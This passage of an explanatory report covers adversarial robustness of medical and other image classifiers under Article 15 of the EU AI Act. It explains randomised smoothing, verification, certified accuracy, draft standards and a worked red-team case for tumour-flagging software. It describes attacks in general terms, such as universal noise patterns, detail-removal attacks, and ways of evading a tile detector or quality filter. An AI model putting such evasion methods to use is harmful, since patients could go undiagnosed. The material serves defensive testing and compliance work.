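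The argument is sound for data of this kind, but it depends on the robust feature being wrong 5% of the time. If the feature were right 99.9% of the time, a model could rely on it and lose almost no accuracy. People recognise nearly all ordinary photographs and are hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that photographs contain such features. The loss in accuracy would then come from current training methods rather than the data.

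Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict. Pang and colleagues argued this in 2022 in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. The standard test requires a model to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even when the perturbation changes the correct answer. A model could pass this test on the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, for example, only by misclassifying them.

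Past results also suggest that clean and robust accuracy don't trade off at a fixed rate. From 2017 to 2024, the best models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.14% to 93.68%, and their robust accuracy rose as well. Designers can also combine an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. MixedNUTS mixes the answers of two such networks and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary model listed there, but that model is smaller, and the best ordinary models reach 99.5%.

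Some tasks provably force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but nobody has proved that recognising photographs or fractures is one of them. With the methods available in 2026, a provider should still expect to lose some clean accuracy, and should measure the loss by comparing the robust model with an ordinary version trained on the same data. That comparison would also support the provider's argument about what balance between accuracy and robustness is "appropriate" under the Act.

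### Protection outside the trained budget

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the changes used in training, but the protection often does not extend much further. In the earlier experiment with clothing images, the model trained at a budget of 0.1 lost most of its robust accuracy at 0.2.

The distance measure used in training matters, as well as the size of the changes it allows. L∞ training prepares a model for small changes spread over the whole image. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model that resists these dense changes may be substantially weaker against sparse ones, which change a few pixels by a large amount, and that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models are also vulnerable to shifted and rotated images.

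Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models divide images into classes as people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. One model might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

Each of the four models agreed with people's individual choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average over the four models had to be 50%, because the two models being compared always gave opposite answers and the person had to choose one of them. The average is therefore not evidence that the models match people poorly. The results do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, even though their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

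Comparing people with 17 other robust models is more informative, because these models played no part in creating the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models share much of human judgement about unusual pictures, but considerably less than people share with each other. For a provider, high robust accuracy near ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence about inputs that do not resemble them.

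### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing provides a proof, and it works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Make a small number of copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on the copies and note the most frequent class. This is the candidate answer.
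3. Make a large number of new noisy copies, often 100,000, and count how many of them the classifier assigns to that class.
4. From this count, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the classifier would return the class if the noise could be drawn for ever.
5. If p is above 0.5, give the class as the answer. Otherwise decline to answer.

The system can then guarantee its answer within a certain L2 distance of the image:

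radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. No change with an L2 distance below 0.64 can change which class is most frequent.

Ford and colleagues used this relation for flat boundaries. Real boundaries curve, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case. For any classifier with the same p, an attacker has to move the image at least as far as it would with a flat boundary to change the most frequent class. The proof does not depend on gradients or on the attacker's method, so it also holds against adaptive attacks.

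The number of copies limits the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same class. The tester still cannot conclude that p is exactly 1, because a rare error might not have appeared. With 99.9% confidence, the lower estimate is the value of p for which 100,000 agreeing copies would have a probability of 0.1%:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.8, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. Using a million copies instead of 100,000 would raise the limit only to about 2.2 and require ten times as much computation. At 1,000 copies per second, certifying one X-ray with 100,000 copies would take 100 seconds.

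A larger σ would also raise the limit, but stronger noise hides more of the image. Designers usually train the classifier on noisy images to reduce this problem, but the noise may still hide a hairline fracture, in which case the certified answer would be a wrong "no fracture".

An L2 radius can look larger than it is because it combines the changes to every number in an image. Changing each number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees resistance to changes of only about 3/255 in every number. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 numbers, and covering a change of 4/255 in each would take a radius of 6.1, more than three times the limit of 1.9.

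### Verification with bounds and solvers

Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly and needs no random copies. The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x = 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network calculates a = x and b = 1 − x, and reports a fracture if a + b − 0.85 is above zero.

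Both a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Using the lowest value of each gives a score of −0.05, so this method cannot rule out a change of answer. But a and b always add up to 1, so the real score is 0.15 for every x. The method failed because it combines the lowest values of a and b, which never occur at the same x.

Splitting the range in two solves the problem here. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, then b is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is at least 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.05. The other half gives the same lower bound, so the network reports a fracture for every permitted input.

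Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the analysis cannot tell which of the two a unit will do, a solver can systematically examine both cases. With 50 such units, there may be up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Good solvers discard most of them early, but the time needed can still grow very quickly with the size of the network and the perturbation budget. A complete solver produces either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example if it has enough time, but neither if it runs out.

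Researchers compare these programs in an annual contest called VNN-COMP, where each program is given a network, a range of inputs and a time limit. The 2022 contest included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the easiest of these allowed a change to only one pixel. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a program can verify. A provider needs to know whether a program can prove a useful budget for the provider's own network in an acceptable time. Such a proof is most realistic for small models, such as a credit-scoring model with a few inputs.

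ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The provider still has to decide which property to prove and what size of perturbation the proof should cover for its product. Following the standard does not in itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Certified accuracies

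Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. If a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly and 450 of those have such a proof, its certified accuracy is 45%. The other 250 correct answers may also be robust, but they lack a proof.

Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model, a five-layer network from 2020, with both figures. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The 2024 leader, at 73.71%, has no certified lower limit, but a new attack would have to cut its accuracy by more than 40 points before the certified model did better. The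 certified model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which would rule it out for almost any product.

Certified results look better for small L2 changes. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. If the attacker alters every number in the image, this budget allows an average change of only about a third of one brightness level, so the 71% is not comparable with the 62% that models reach under attack at 4/255.

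According to Huang and colleagues, certified defences often still take much longer to run or do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained models. A provider may reasonably prefer the model with the higher measured accuracy, but should then describe that accuracy as a test result, not a guarantee.

### What a certificate proves

Suppose a laboratory certifies that an X-ray model's answer on a particular image cannot change if the image is altered within an L2 distance of 0.64. A hospital may assume the guarantee is broader, but it covers only that image and alterations within that distance.

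A robustness certificate applies to one image. A certified accuracy of 60% on a test set suggests that the proof will work for about 60% of similar images, but it does not identify which future patients' images those will be. A hospital can calculate a certified radius for each new X-ray if it has time. But nobody yet knows the correct diagnosis for that X-ray, and the certificate shows only that the model's answer is stable, which would also be true of a model that always answered "no fracture".

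A large certified radius is not evidence that an image is genuine, because an attacker may have altered the new X-ray before the system calculated its radius. If the change was smaller than the radius, the original image lies within the certified distance and would have received the same answer. If the change was larger, the altered image can have both a wrong answer and a large certified radius.

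Randomised smoothing can also give too large a radius by chance. At 99.9% confidence, the probability of this is at most one in 1,000 for each calculation, so about ten of 10,000 X-rays could have radii that are too large.

A robustness certificate covers one version of a model and no longer applies once the provider retrains the model. With randomised smoothing, the certificate covers the whole procedure of adding noise to the input and counting the model's answers. A provider that skipped this procedure in its product to save time, and ran the classifier alone, would have no guarantee for what it sold.

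A sticker changes an image by far more than the L2 limit of 1.9. Turning four pixels of a black-and-white image from black to white gives an L2 distance of 2, and doing the same to 400 pixels gives a distance of 20. A certificate for small changes across the image does not cover such patches, but researchers have designed separate certificates for patches of limited size.

The proof also starts from the input values the model receives. Moving a lamp or tilting the camera can change thousands of those values at once, and the resulting image may be numerically far from the certified one even though the scene looks much the same. To prove anything about such changes, the provider of a camera system would first need to work out which images they can produce, and for most real scenes nobody can yet describe that set exactly.

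## What a provider has to do and document

Neither robust training nor a proof protects a model against every input, so a provider also has to plan for attacks that get through. Article 15(5) calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The Act does not define these verbs, but CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 defines a detection measure as one that identifies an attack or attempted attack, and a control as one that limits, contains or manages the consequences over time.

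In the same draft, CEN-CENELEC counts both technical and organisational action as measures. This helps providers who rely on human checks, because Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. A standard cannot change the Act, but a provider who followed a cited standard with this definition would have good grounds for counting human checks as measures.

### A measure for each verb

Adversarial training can help prevent attacks, but it takes more computing power and lowers ordinary accuracy, as described earlier. If the provider trained against small changes to every pixel, an attacker would try a different attack, such as a patch or a rotation.

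A provider can monitor queries to detect attacks. Square Attack may submit up to 5,000 nearly identical images, which an honest user would hardly ever do. If the system blocks an account after 20 near-copies in a day, an attacker with 50 accounts would need five days to submit them all. Monitoring requires storing images or their fingerprints, which is sensitive when the images show patients, and the system will sometimes block a user who is resubmitting a bad scan. An attacker can get around the monitoring by opening more accounts, cropping each copy differently so that the fingerprints don't match, or developing the attack on another model and submitting only one image.

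When an alarm goes off, the system can pass the case to a person or a second sensor. If a hospital checks 500 images a day and 2% trigger an alarm, someone has to examine ten images a day, which takes an hour at six minutes each. An attacker might avoid triggering the alarm, or trigger it so often that the staff make it less sensitive.

Retraining on the successful attacks can fix a weakness. The provider then has to validate the new version, and if the change is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Retraining may stop the known attacks from working but leave others, so an attacker would run the same search against the new version. If the provider retrains on images from users, an attacker can also submit images meant to corrupt the training data.

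One control is to limit what a single output can trigger. A bank might let its model approve loans only up to €5,000 and send larger ones to an employee. This takes up staff time and slows down honest applicants. An attacker who can fool the model could apply for 20 loans of €4,900 under different names and get €98,000, so the bank also needs a limit on total automatic lending.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) arrange such measures for language models in five layers: the user interface, an input filter, the model itself, an output filter, and checks by whoever uses the result. They expect some attacks to succeed anyway, so they judge a system partly by how it handles those attacks.

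The provider has to measure the layers' combined failure rate by attacking the whole system. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks, multiplying their failure rates gives a combined rate of 0.1%, but only if the layers fail independently. An attacker who knows about all three will search for an input that passes them together.

### The draft standard

CEN-CENELEC sent the draft standard prEN 18282 to its members on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The public enquiry in Germany ran until 15 July, and CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have announced the enquiry's outcome. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but it already listed that date in June, before the enquiry closed. The draft costs at least €149.80 in Germany.

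The free sample of the draft ends partway through the definitions. Its contents list shows how the committee has organised the later clauses, but not what they require:

| Clause | Headings within it |
|---|---|
| 10.3 Adversarial attacks or model evasion | General; prevent; detect; respond; resolve; control |
| 11.5 Adversarial testing | General requirements; identification of relevant attacks; test design and execution; attacker knowledge assumptions |
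| 11.9 Acceptance criteria | None |
| 12 Documentation | General requirements; circumstances; vulnerabilities; threats; risks; measures and testing; instructions for use |

The heading on attacker knowledge, for instance, does not reveal whether a provider must run white-box tests.

CEN-CENELEC limits the draft to weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The first sentence of Article 15(5) is broader and covers any attempt by an unauthorised third party to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. For example, an attacker who wants to alter X-rays in a hospital's archive may first have to steal a password. The draft covers the altered X-rays, but the provider needs other standards or its own measures to prevent the password theft. Annex ZA of the draft sets out which of the Act's requirements the standard aims to cover.

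CEN-CENELEC's planned technical report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain how the standards fit together. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

Outsiders have little insight into how the standards are developed. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make this process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

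### Routes to presumed conformity

Providers can show that a system complies with Article 15 without following a standard, but they then have to make the whole case themselves.

The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard cited in the Official Journal for a presumption of conformity under Article 40. That standard supports Article 17, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The citation came about ten months after the standard's enquiry closed. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the draft standard prEN 18282 around May 2027, about seven months before Article 15 applies to Annex III systems.

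The Commission's common specifications under Article 41 would give the same presumption. They would be stricter for providers than a standard, because a provider who departed from them would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Article 42 adds the two routes described earlier, through the Cybersecurity Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions:

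- The product meets that Act's essential cybersecurity requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

A manufacturer therefore still needs evidence about adversarial examples. The route also covers only cybersecurity, so the manufacturer needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness under Article 15.

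The standards for this route are also unfinished. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes the drafts, which cover products such as connected toys and password managers, as candidates for harmonised status. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, but publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

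### Who checks the system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider needs a conformity assessment, which leads to the CE marking. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applied cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
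| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. A market surveillance authority takes its place for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The delay to the standards affects who assesses biometric systems, because their providers cannot choose to assess themselves without a cited standard or common specification for Article 15.

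A company that sells CV-ranking software can declare its own product compliant without any outside test. Self-testing worked badly in research, where outsiders later broke defences that their designers had tested. The company can still hire independent attackers, and their report would be stronger evidence than its own.

Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand further tests and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. White-box testing by the notified body is therefore a last resort, which makes the provider's own white-box test very important.

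### Documentation, instructions and monitoring

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the metrics for robustness, the cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports. If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, it has to describe in detail what it did instead. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

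Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose organising the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and to reasons the claim might be wrong. For example, a provider might claim that nobody can submit an altered image, and cite a test of the digital signatures as evidence. The claim might be wrong because an attacker could steal the signing key. When someone discovers a new attack, the provider can see which claims it affects.

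Besides the accuracy figure required by Article 15(3), the instructions for use must state, under Article 13, the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could change it. A hospital would learn more from a statement of what the attacker knew, what changes the attacker could make and what share of attacks succeeded than from the phrase "tested against adversarial attacks".

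Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale, throughout its lifetime. The system has to keep logs, and deployers have to monitor it and inform the provider about risks. If the provider learns that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, generally within 15 days and sometimes sooner. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting system. An attack that a doctor notices in time may harm nobody and so fall outside these rules. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues say it is unclear whether repeated near misses could count as proof of poor risk management. Providers still have good reason to record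 near misses, since a later attack may succeed.

### A worked case: software that flags tumours

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected tumours on scanned tissue samples. A pathologist reads every slide and starts with the marked ones. EU law on in vitro diagnostics normally requires a notified body to assess cancer software like this, which makes it high-risk under Article 6(1). Article 15 would apply to it from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits the article for such products. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts in vitro diagnostics, so the company can't use compliance with that act to be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

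The company first identifies how someone could interfere with an image. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways. An attacker could alter a scan in the hospital's archive, during transmission, or at a web portal where other hospitals upload scans for a second opinion. Someone could also build a microscopic pattern into a glass slide or cover slip, which the scanner would record along with the tissue.

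In the company's main threat model, the attacker can alter stored scans and wants one patient's tumour to go unmarked. The company's software builds on a publicly available pathology model, so the attacker can download that model and practise on it without limit, but they get one attempt on the real scan. They may change each pixel by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels or remove fine detail, as long as a pathologist would not notice.

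### What the kidney-cancer study measured

For realistic attacks, the provider can look at the kidney-cancer study that Tamponi and colleagues use as an example. The models in that study sorted known kidney tumours into three subtypes, although Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting cancer.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared ResNet, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained the models on slides from 897 patients and tested them on 249 patients from Aachen. Both models scored about 0.96 at separating the subtypes on unaltered slides, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Under the strongest of three PGD attacks, ResNet's score fell to 0.429 and the transformer's to 0.827. Adversarial training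 raised ResNet's score under that attack to 0.932 and reduced its score on unaltered slides only from 0.960 to 0.954.

They also ran six attacks on 450 small image tiles. The table gives the share of tiles on which each attack changed the prediction, at the highest of the three main strengths:

| Attack | ResNet | ResNet, adversarially trained | Transformer | Transformer, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
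| FGSM | 46.00% | 6.44% | 12.89% | 3.56% |
| PGD | 50.22% | 6.67% | 14.44% | 3.78% |
| Square | 24.00% | 2.00% | 3.11% | 0.90% |
| FAB | 44.44% | 6.67% | 12.00% | 3.78% |
| AutoAttack | 48.67% | 6.89% | 13.33% | 3.78% |
| AdvDrop | 55.78% | 75.78% | 45.11% | 64.44% |

AdvDrop removes fine detail from an image, while the other five attacks add small changes. Adversarial training made those five much less successful but made both models more vulnerable to AdvDrop. If the company left out AdvDrop, its report would show only the improvement.

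Two unexpected results call for some caution about the exact figures. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD but did slightly worse than PGD on the ordinary models. AdvDrop succeeded on 68.67% of tiles against ResNet at its lowest setting but on only 55.78% at its highest, although a larger budget should normally help the attacker. Some of the searches may have been too weak, or the way successes were counted may have affected the results.

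The attack budgets are a bigger problem for the company. Apart from AdvDrop, which has its own scale, the attacks in the table changed each pixel by at most 0.0015. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 0.4 of a level on the 256-level scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the altered image would round the change away. These attacks are realistic for someone who can alter the image inside the software, but the attacker in the company's case edits stored scans and needs a change of at least one level.

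At a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, the transformer lost its advantage. AutoAttack succeeded on 55.78% of tiles against the transformer and 54.89% against ResNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider this budget less relevant because people may start to notice the changes. But their estimate of what people notice came from one doctor who looked at altered versions of three tiles. They tested no budgets between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range that includes the company's limit of 8 levels.

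Transformers have been recommended for pathology because of their "inherent protection", but the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues makes this advice look too optimistic. They used one public transformer to develop a single noise pattern, then added it to images the model had not seen. The pattern changed pixels by up to 20 units, presumably brightness levels, and reduced the model's accuracy in recognising tissue types from 97.37% to 12.27%. It also reduced a second model's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and a third's from 96.42% to 48.69%, without any access to either model. Developing the pattern took about 13 minutes and 900 images. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

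The company therefore runs gradient attacks, Square Attack and AdvDrop on its own model, and adds a noise pattern developed on the public model. It tests budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 20 levels to get a robustness curve. It also adapts AutoAttack to software that gives only two answers.

### Attacking the whole product

The product contains more than a model, and each extra part could help or hurt. Wang and colleagues found that blurring the images removed most of the effect of their standard attack, but accuracy dropped sharply again when they included the blur in the search for a new attack pattern. The blur also removed detail that pathologists need. Another defence, which adds trained "robustness tokens" to a model, reduced one model's accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 9.96%.

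They also trained a small detector that caught 99.66% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. These rates apply to the kind of noise the detector learned to find. If the company cut each slide into 100 tiles and checked each one, a clean slide would cause 1.3 false alarms on average. The company might therefore raise an alarm only when the detector flags at least ten tiles. An attacker who knew this could alter nine tiles, which may be enough to hide a small tumour.

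Attackers could also exploit filters that discard poor-quality images. In the kidney study, software discarded blurred tiles before they reached the model. If a product had a similar filter, an attacker could remove just enough detail from the tumour tiles for the filter to discard them, and the tumour would go unmarked without any error by the model.

The company hires an outside team to attack everything together, including the filter, the detector and the rule for combining tiles. The team uses 300 tumour slides that the software normally marks. These invented results are for a budget of 8 levels:

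| Attack | Slides on which the tumour went unmarked |
|---|---|
| Noise pattern from the public model | 36 (12%) |
| Gradient attacks and Square on the company's model | 45 (15%) |
| AdvDrop | 60 (20%) |
| Adaptive attack on the whole product | 84 (28%) |
| At least one of these | 90 (30%) |

The company reports 30%. With 300 slides, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and the 30% figure covers only the attacks the team tried.

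### Setting a threshold and judging what remains

Nobody knows how often people will attack such software, so the company sets its risk threshold for a patient who has been targeted. Before testing, it decides that this patient's risk of a missed tumour must not exceed 1%. If it chose the number afterwards, it could pick one that the product already met.

Without an attack, the software fails to mark 3% of tumours and the pathologist misses 5% of those, so the risk of a missed tumour is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%. Under attack, the software fails to mark the same 3% plus 30% of the other 97%, or about 32% in total. If the pathologist still misses 5% of these, the risk is 1.6%, and the product fails.

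The pathologist's 5% miss rate is the most uncertain number. Pathologists who get used to reliable software may look less carefully at unmarked slides. If they missed 20% of the unmarked tumours, the targeted patient's risk would be 6.4%. The company should therefore measure how pathologists perform with its product, including on slides where the software is wrong.

To reduce the risk, the company adds digital signatures like those suggested earlier for X-rays, and the signature check now rejects the outside team's altered files. Submitting another 300 would add little evidence, because the check either works or has a flaw. So the team instead tries to steal the signing key and to get an unsigned file accepted.

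Second-opinion scans from other hospitals often have no signature. The software does not analyse unsigned scans, so the pathologist reads them without its help. This makes the product less useful to those hospitals, but it keeps the threshold intact.

Someone who controls the scanner or tampers with the glass slide could still succeed. For these cases, the company can adopt the procedure Wang and colleagues propose. If the detector raises an alarm, the laboratory scans the slide again. A clean second scan suggests that someone altered the digital file. If the alarm returns, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean. If that slide also raises an alarm, the problem is probably in the scanner. Otherwise, it is probably in the patient's slide.

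Under Article 9(5), the company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It might argue that such attacks need physical access or control of the scanner, and that a pathologist reads every slide. If it relies on the pathologist, the instructions must make reading every slide a condition of use. If a hospital let the software clear unmarked slides by itself, an attack on the scanner as effective as the earlier ones would leave a targeted patient with a 32% risk.

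### When to test again

The draft standard has a clause headed "Life cycle triggers". In this example, the company writes its own list:

| Trigger | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model version or a new public base model | All attacks, including the adaptive one |
| A change to the filter, detector or alarm rule | The adaptive attack |
| A new scanner, staining method or laboratory | Accuracy on unaltered slides, then a sample of the attacks |
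| A new published attack that fits the threat model | That attack, adapted to the product |
| Permission to clear slides without a pathologist | The whole assessment, starting with the threat model |

New equipment belongs on the list even though it isn't an attack. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* points out that scanners, staining and tissue processing affect the errors such software makes, and calls for validation in each laboratory and on each scanner.

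The company also monitors how often pathologists find tumours that the software did not mark. At a hospital with 200 tumour slides a month, a 3% miss rate means an average of six missed tumours. Fifteen or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 700, so the company would investigate. This check would almost certainly not detect an attack on a single patient, which adds only one missed tumour.

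### What the documentation would show

The documentation would show which attackers the company considered, what they could change and how often they succeeded against a stated version of the product. A notified body could check that the company set the threshold before testing and that the outside team attacked the filter and the detector. It could also see why the company added signatures, and repeat the tests.

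The 30% would still be a lower-bound estimate of how often an attacker could hide a tumour on an unsigned scan, because a better attack might hide more. The documentation would not establish how often attacks happen, or how the product performs on scanners the company had not tested. The company could report how pathologists behaved in a study, but not whether they will be as careful after two years of using the software.
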